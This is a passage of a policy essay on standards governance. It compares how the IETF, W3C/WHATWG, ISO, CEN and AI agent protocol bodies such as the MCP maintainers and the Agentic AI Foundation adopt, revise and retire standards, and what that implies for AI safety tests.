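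The guide weakens the claim that companies needed a separate protocol, though it appeared nine years after Kennedy's letter. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in (D)TLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026) proposes to deprecate the old method, RSA key exchange, in TLS 1.2 as well. ETSI has continued its separate work with *Quantum-Safe Enterprise Transport Security (QSETS)* (2026), which adapts inspection to encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers.

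### HTML and the WHATWG

The companies that left in the TLS case got a variant for their own networks, while the browser makers who left the W3C process in 2004 eventually took over the main standard.

HTML is the language of web pages. The W3C planned to replace it with XHTML 2, a cleaner language that was not compatible with existing pages. At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, but most participants voted against the proposal. Within days, people from Mozilla, Opera and Apple announced the WHATWG, a group to continue the work outside the W3C.

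The browser makers did not need another body's approval, because a feature exists on the web once browsers support it. Simcoe (2013), in *Governing the Anti-commons*, notes that small consortia often get their legitimacy from members who can supply a large share of a standard's users by themselves. His example is USB, which Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Compaq backed from the start.

The W3C conceded in stages. In 2007 it formed a new HTML group, which started from the WHATWG's text, and in 2009 it abandoned XHTML 2. The two organisations then disagreed about whether HTML should have finished editions or change continuously, and they maintained separate versions for several years. In May 2019 they agreed that the WHATWG would write the only HTML standard. The W3C stopped publishing its own but could still comment on the WHATWG's standard and endorse snapshots of it.

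The move to the WHATWG changed how decisions were made. Anyone can propose a change there, but an editor decides what goes into the text. A new feature normally needs at least two browser makers to be interested and none to object, which gives browser makers alone something like a veto. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla form the steering group that settles disputes.

Blind users could lose from this, as a dispute over "longdesc" shows. Some of their advocates wanted to keep this feature, which links an image to a detailed description. The W3C published it as a separate extension in 2015, while the WHATWG's standard lists it as obsolete. Critics argued that websites seldom used it correctly, so removing it may have done blind users little harm. But its supporters had a formal way to pursue it at the W3C that they lacked at the WHATWG.

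The move also had safety benefits. The WHATWG wrote down exactly how browsers should handle badly written pages, so browsers differed less in ways attackers could exploit. If the majority at the 2004 workshop could have held the browser makers to XHTML 2, this work might have come much later.

### Protocols for AI agents

Developers of AI agents started their protocols outside the standards bodies. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI models to tools such as calendars and databases. In April 2025 Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents built by different companies exchange tasks. That June, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects.

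The Agentic AI Foundation began on 9 December 2025 as part of the Linux Foundation, with MCP among its first projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). A2A has since moved there, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's website.

#### Who decides

A governing board oversees the Agentic AI Foundation. According to the foundation, its technical committee reviews proposals for new projects and has one representative from each of the eight companies in the highest membership class. Anyone can watch the meetings. *Agentic AI Foundation*, a developer's blog post, lists the eight as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and says the projects control their own technical direction.

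MCP's 2025 rules give seats to individuals and reserve none for companies. Core maintainers decide on proposed changes, and the lead maintainers, who worked for Anthropic at the time, can veto a decision. This is closer to the WHATWG's editor model than to an ISO/IEC ballot. A2A began at the Linux Foundation with a committee of technology companies that aims for consensus but can settle disputes by majority vote.

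Working software helps a proposal considerably. WorkOS, a software company, reports from a panel that people who propose a change to MCP are usually asked whether they have tried it. This filters out designs that don't work, but it favours people who have the resources to build a prototype. A consumer group could explain why agents should ask before spending money, yet have nobody to write the code.

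#### How security features arrived

The first version of MCP had no standard way to control who could use a remote tool. A revision in March 2025 added one, based on OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons. In June another revision required clients to specify which server an access token was for, so that a malicious server could not use it elsewhere. The maintainers had added and then repaired an important security feature within seven months of the protocol's release, though authorisation remained optional.

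The 2025 versions also said that a person "should" always be able to refuse an agent's use of a tool. This was only a recommendation, so a product without this control could still comply. A protocol can't easily verify that a person is watching, which may explain the wording, but a requirement would have let customers hold suppliers to it.

The revision of 28 July 2026 changed authorisation again and removed the sessions in which servers had kept information between requests. Its main purpose was to let services handle more traffic. The Agentic AI Foundation warns in its guidance that the revision also changes the security model, because servers now have to protect state information in new ways.

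#### The IETF, the W3C and NIST

The slower organisations still write some of the standards that faster ones depend on. MCP's maintainers could add authorisation quickly partly because they used OAuth, a standard that an IETF group had spent years developing. In addition to its AI Preferences work, the IETF chartered a group in 2025 on how automated visitors can prove their identity to websites.

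One W3C community group is discussing protocols for agents, and another is developing WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools directly to agents. Community groups can publish reports, but these are not W3C standards. NIST announced an initiative on standards for AI agents in early 2026 and asked for comments on how to identify agents and limit what they can do. It can convene companies and publish guidance, but it doesn't control either protocol.

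A developer who dislikes a security requirement in one of these bodies can propose an optional extension, which MCP allows, or use another protocol. The Agentic AI Foundation's overview of online shopping by agents names four protocols that cover different parts of a purchase. A strict rule in one of them may not protect a customer if the weak point is in another.

### Speed and representation

The cases differ widely in how long the work took and who could decide. The times are only roughly comparable, because a whole protocol takes more work than one feature.

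| Work | Time | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| First authorisation rules in MCP | 4 months after MCP's release | A small group of maintainers |
| ETSI's version of TLS 1.3 | Begun in 2017, published in October 2018 | ETSI's cybersecurity committee |
| TLS 1.3 at the IETF | More than 4 years | An open working group, by rough consensus, then the steering group |
| EN 18286 on quality management | 3 years and 5 months from request to citation | National standards bodies, then the Commission |
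| HTML5 at the W3C | More than 7 years | W3C members and staff |

In *ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management*, Farrell complained that ETSI had started and finished a standard in about the time the IETF's open process took to reject one. But fast work is not always careless. MCP's maintainers could correct a weak authorisation scheme in three months, while the national bodies behind EN 18286 would have needed much longer.

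The faster groups represent fewer interests. JTC 21 includes experts from consumer and trade union organisations, though they have no vote. The Agentic AI Foundation announced that 97 new members joined in February 2026, but its technical committee has seats only for the eight companies. No regulator has a seat, nor does any group representing people whom agents may harm.

Formal standards bodies could still become involved later. Simcoe describes consortia in which a few companies write a specification and then take it to an accredited body for approval, which avoids some early conflict and adds a wider consensus process at the end. If MCP took that route, national bodies could ask for compulsory human approval of risky actions. But by then companies would already have thousands of products that comply with the version that makes approval optional, and they could keep using that version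 if the vote went against them.

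## How adopted standards are revised or left in force

Once a standard is published, deadlock leaves companies with the existing text, whereas before publication it left them with no standard. Changing that text takes as many votes as adopting it did, so the threshold that delayed the standard also makes it hard to revise.

### Scheduled reviews

At least every five years, ISO asks its national member bodies to vote on whether to confirm, revise or amend, or withdraw each standard. According to OECD's *ISO Systematic Review (SR)*, the responsible committee can start a review sooner, and if it doesn't, a ballot opens automatically at five years. Technical specifications come up for review after three years, according to ANSI, and technical reports only on request. A participating member that misses one review ballot can lose that status.

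ISO and IEC require only a simple majority of the participating members voting, unless their rules specify otherwise. The vote can be close even for a successful standard. In ISO's 2020 review of ISO 9001, the quality management standard, 36 members voted to confirm it, 32 to revise or amend it and none to withdraw it, according to IAQG, the aerospace industry's quality group.

Starting a revision is much easier than finishing one. The new text has to pass the same ballots as a new standard, so it fails if more than a quarter of the votes are negative. Suppose 30 countries vote on a test for software used in hiring. Sixteen can start a revision, but eight can later reject the result, which leaves the old test in force.

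JTC 1, the parent committee of the AI subcommittee SC 42, has also had the option of "stabilizing" a standard, which exempts it from review ballots. This makes sense for a file format that nobody is developing further, but for an AI safety test it would remove the only automatic review of whether the test still works.

The European bodies have similar schedules. CEN's *Review of European Standards* describes a 20-week ballot that opens once a standard is five years old. Members say what they recommend, whether they would help with a revision, and whether their country's regulations refer to the standard. CENELEC starts its review after four years at the latest, and the technical body responsible for the standard decides by simple majority. A national committee or the European Commission can ask for an earlier review.

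CEN applies its special voting rules to adopting, revising and withdrawing standards that the Commission has requested. The three countries that could have blocked an AI Act standard in CEN can therefore also block its replacement. A dissatisfied country cannot use a conflicting national standard instead, because CEN's members must withdraw any such standard, according to SBS's *How are standards drafted*. On CEN's timetable, EN 18286 would have its first scheduled review in 2031.

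### The review that never happened

The IETF's 1996 rules also required the steering group to review each standard two years after publication, and annually after that, until it reached the highest level of maturity. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) acknowledged that these reviews had not taken place, said that their absence had revealed no ill effects, and abolished the requirement. Carpenter (2025), a former IETF chair, wrote that as far as he knew the periodic review had never happened in 29 years.

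An IETF standard does not expire on a set date and stays in force until somebody acts. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft update of the rules, requires a new version of an established standard to go through the whole process as if it were a new specification. Anyone can request that a standard be retired, but retiring it requires a last call to the whole IETF and the steering group's approval.

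A replacement does not necessarily retire the old version either. The IESG (2011), the IETF's steering group, explained that the IETF may keep several versions for people who already use them. The IESG (2014) later distinguished "obsolete" documents, which a newer version has replaced, from "historic" ones, whose technology the IETF has retired. A company can keep using an obsolete version for years before the IETF tells it to stop.

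### How far opinion has to move

The voting threshold determines how far members' preferences must shift before they can change a standard. Suppose the earlier committee of nine, whose members prefer strictness levels from 1 to 9, has a standard at level 5. New evidence of danger then raises every member's preferred level by the same amount. The members can tighten the standard only once it falls outside the gridlock interval, the range of levels at which no change can win the required majority.

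| Votes needed | Rise in preferred levels before the members can tighten the standard |
|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | Any rise |
| 6 of 9 | More than 1 |
| 7 of 9 | More than 2 |
| 9 of 9 | More than 4 |

The ISO/IEC rule for approving an International Standard is roughly equivalent to requiring seven votes out of nine. Under this rule, the committee would be unable to make the test stricter even if every member's preferred level of strictness rose by one or two levels. It would also be unable to relax the test if reassuring evidence lowered everyone's preferred level by the same amount.

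In the model, members vote only according to how strict they want the standard to be. In practice they also consider the products that already comply with it. Two decisions about web encryption suggest that this consideration can matter more than the voting rule.

### RC4 and old versions of TLS

RC4 is a cipher that many websites once used to encrypt connections. *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites* (Popov, 2015) banned it from every version of TLS, citing research on its weaknesses dating back to 2001. The most serious result, from July 2013, showed how an attacker could use about 67 million (2²⁶) connections to recover text that a browser encrypts repeatedly. Popov described such attacks as on the verge of becoming practical, so the ban came before criminals could easily use them.

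The formal procedure took up little of the time between the discovery and the ban. Tripwire, a security company, dates the first draft of the ban to 21 July 2014, more than a decade after researchers published the first weaknesses and a year after the 2013 attack. The IETF then took only seven months to agree on it, publishing the final document on 18 February 2015.

The IETF published TLS 1.0 in 1999 and released TLS 1.1 in 2006 to fix weaknesses in it. TLS 1.2 replaced both in 2008, but the IETF did not forbid the old versions until March 2021, when it published *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (Moriarty and Farrell, 2021). That document changed the IETF's general advice on TLS from saying that software "should not" use the two versions to saying that it "must not".

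| Technology | Warning | Ban | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| RC4 | First weaknesses published, 2001 | February 2015 | About 13 years |
| RC4 in TLS | Attack published, July 2013 | February 2015 | 19 months |
| TLS 1.0 | TLS 1.1 published to fix its weaknesses, 2006 | March 2021 | About 15 years |
| TLS 1.1 | TLS 1.2 published, 2008 | March 2021 | More than 12 years |

These intervals don't measure how long people were in danger. Developers had found ways to counter the known attacks on old TLS versions, and a website could switch to TLS 1.2 as soon as its software and its visitors' browsers supported it. Offering an old version also did less harm if almost nobody used it.

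Nothing in the two documents suggests that a minority blocked an earlier ban. The obstacle Moriarty and Farrell emphasise is that anyone who follows the ban can no longer connect to equipment that supports only the old versions. They acted partly because the developers of at least one widely used software library already planned to drop these versions. The ban therefore partly confirmed what developers were already doing, and gave others a justification for cutting off old equipment.

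The old versions were also harder to remove because other standards cited them. Moriarty and Farrell had to update 84 IETF documents, including those for email and internet telephony, that referred to a version of TLS or its datagram variant that the IETF was retiring. Some still recommended TLS 1.0 as the most widely used version. If the standards for AI risk management, logging and human oversight all cited the same edition of a safety test, they too would need updating when a committee replaced the test.

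The RC4 and TLS cases cast some doubt on Housley and colleagues' conclusion that the missing reviews had done no harm. By the time they wrote in 2011, researchers had known about weaknesses in RC4 for ten years. A review might only have produced another warning, but someone would have had to explain why the cipher was still acceptable. A single decision-maker can also be slow to act. NIST removed the suspect Dual EC generator from its draft guidance seven months after the press reports of 2013, but almost seven years after Microsoft researchers explained the possible back door.

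### Agreement within a year

The IETF agreed much faster on how to describe mass surveillance. The first article based on Edward Snowden's documents appeared on 6 June 2013. In May 2014, 11 months later, the IETF published *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014), committing itself to designing protocols that make such monitoring harder where possible.

Participants showed where they agreed at a meeting in November 2013. Russ Housley (2013), in *IETF88 Technical Plenary hums*, recorded their answers to five questions:

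| Statement | Response |
|---|---|
| The IETF is willing to respond to pervasive surveillance | Overwhelming yes, silence for no |
| Such surveillance is an attack that new standards must take into account | Very strong yes, silence for no |
| Standards should include encryption where practical, even without checking who is at the other end | Strong yes, silence for no |
| The IETF should aim for encryption from end to end, even where equipment in between handles the traffic | Mixed, but more yes than no |
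| The IETF should create secure alternatives to popular insecure protocols | Mostly yes, some no |

Opposition was audible only when the statements affected equipment and protocols that people already used. Some participants complained that the wording made the hums impossible to interpret, and supporters of surveillance may have kept quiet in a room full of angry engineers. But the pattern fits what happened in the IETF's HTTP group, which was arguing that month about whether to require encryption and never agreed to do so.

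Farrell and Tschofenig's document on monitoring contains no specific requirement. They accept that network operators need some monitoring to keep their systems working, and leave the right balance to be decided in later cases. Nobody had to change a product because of the document, so opponents had little to lose by letting it pass.

The IETF had also settled part of the question years before, so participants in 2013 were mostly applying an existing position to new facts. *Packed IAB Plenary Debates Pervasive Monitoring Attacks* (Marsan, 2014) reports that Carpenter reminded the meeting of two earlier debates. After the first, in 1996, the IETF's leaders called for everyone to have access to strong encryption. After the second, in 1999, they declined to consider wiretapping as a requirement for standards.

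The last call on the IETF's 2014 monitoring policy drew more than 1,000 emails. Stephen Farrell, who co-wrote the policy, recalls in *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations* that most people supported the message but some objected to making it official IETF policy. The objection was significant because the policy shifted the burden of argument to protocol designers, who since 2014 have had to be able to explain, if asked, how they considered monitoring. Farrell says that many working groups have cited the policy to justify further work on security.

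A standards body could probably agree quickly that AI developers should test for dangerous capabilities. Agreeing on specific tests would take longer, because a test can show that a product already on sale is unsafe. The principle would still help if it required anyone who wanted to leave out a test to explain why.

### Harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is probably harder to revise than an IETF protocol, because companies adopt it partly for its legal benefit. Suppose a provider of hiring software has spent €100,000 to comply with the first edition of a standard, and complying with a stricter second edition would cost another €40,000. The provider is now choosing between a test it passes and one it may fail, rather than between a test and no test. Even a provider that opposed the first edition may come to defend it, because new competitors still have to spend the €100,000.

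A revised edition provides the presumption of conformity only once the Commission has assessed and cited it. EN 18286 took legal effect three months after it was adopted. Unless it also keeps complying with the old edition, a provider that switches to a stricter edition during such a gap loses the presumption and cannot be sure of regaining it.

Governments and the European Parliament can challenge a weak standard without waiting for the committee to revise it, by raising a formal objection under Article 11 of the EU's standardisation regulation. The European Commission could then restrict the standard's citation, removing the presumption of conformity from one inadequate clause, such as a test for discrimination, without affecting the rest of the standard.

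This route gets around the voting rules of CEN and CENELEC, since three large countries can't save a citation that the Commission wants to withdraw. But an objector has to persuade an institution that approved the same text earlier, and show that the standard falls short of the law, which is difficult when the law is vague. The European Union (2012) stated in the preamble to the standardisation regulation that legislators should define requirements precisely so that standards bodies don't misinterpret them. But the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A government that considers a 5 per cent rate of wrongful rejections too high would have trouble proving that the Act forbids it.

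A successful objection removes a standard's presumption of conformity without correcting the text. Companies could still follow the standard, but they would have to defend their methods to the authorities until the committee revised it or the Commission wrote common specifications. The prospect of losing the presumption may be a committee's best incentive to fix its own standard.

### Review cycles and the pace of AI

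ISO's five-year review cycle suits standards for materials such as cement better than standards for AI. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol added authorisation rules in March 2025 and closed a gap in them that June. Under ISO's schedule, the first automatic review ballot on those rules would not have opened until 2030.

Safety tests could go out of date in the same way. Suppose that, under a standard, a model's failure to break into a simulated company network counts as evidence that it can't carry out serious cyberattacks. If, eight months later, every leading model can break in, the test no longer distinguishes between them, but ISO's first automatic ballot is still more than four years away. Even for a Technical Specification, the ballot would be more than two years away.

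A committee can start a revision early, but it must notice the problem, agree that it matters and then write a new test. The Commission originally allowed 23 months for the AI Act standards, which is enough time for several generations of models to appear. A procedural requirement, such as having an outside team attack the system before release, still makes sense after the models improve, which is one good reason for committees to prefer procedures to fixed tests.

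### Expiry dates, schedules and separate test documents

The strongest remedy is an expiry date. If a standard lapses after two years unless members renew it, supporters of the existing text can no longer keep it in force by doing nothing. The IETF already marks its working drafts as expired after six months without a change, but it sets no expiry date for finished standards.

The effect of expiry on safety depends on what applies afterwards. In the example with nine members and a six-vote rule, no change to a standard at level 5 can pass. If the standard expires and no law applies, the members could agree on any level from 1 to 8. If a strict law at level 9 applies instead, the range is 3 to 8. In both cases the new standard could be stricter or weaker than the old one, depending on who drafts it. Each renewal also requires another round of meetings, which favours companies over the consumer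 groups and unions that struggled to attend the first. Expiry therefore looks safer where a strict law would apply in the standard's absence, as it may for high-risk systems in the EU, than for frontier models at ISO/IEC, where companies would be left with no standard.

Scheduled revision is gentler, because the old text remains in force while the committee works. The IETF's experience shows that a schedule achieves little if ignoring it has no consequences. ISO's automatic ballots avoid that problem, but a majority can still vote to confirm an outdated test. For AI Act standards that skip the formal vote, CEN and CENELEC have promised to start on the next version immediately, beginning with the deferred comments, but the promise doesn't include a deadline for finishing it.

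A third approach is to keep the lasting duties in the main standard and put the tests in a separate document that experts can update more often. Many of the 84 documents that Moriarty and Farrell had to change named a particular version of TLS. If those documents had cited the IETF's current advice on TLS instead, a single update might have been enough. An AI standard could require developers to use the current edition of a test collection, and a smaller committee could replace the tests every six months.

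The separate document would have to be binding, since a company can ignore tests in an informative annex. This creates a legal difficulty for harmonised standards, because a private committee could change the conditions for a presumption of conformity without the Commission's approval if the Commission cites a standard that points to whatever tests are current. If the Commission has to assess each new edition, updates will be much slower. It could perhaps approve the main text once and give itself a short period to reject each new set of tests.

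Whoever controls the test document could also weaken the standard without changing the main text. Updates to encryption standards have mostly made them stricter, partly because attacks improve and few users want a broken cipher. AI developers have stronger reasons to want a test removed. When models begin to score highly on a test of cyber capabilities, independent researchers may ask for a harder one, while a developer whose release would be delayed by the result may argue that the test is out of date. Both would be right that the test needs replacing, and a fast procedure would help whichever had more influence over the new version.

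High thresholds protect strict measures from pressure to relax them. After the TLS group decided to remove static RSA from TLS 1.3, the banks could not get consensus to bring back an equivalent. A standards body could try to keep that protection and still allow quick improvements by requiring a simple majority to tighten a test and three quarters to relax it. But members would then argue about which changes count as tightening. For example, they might disagree about raising the required accuracy of a skin cancer detector from 98 to 99 per cent, because where melanomas are rare, software that misses every one of them could pass at either level.
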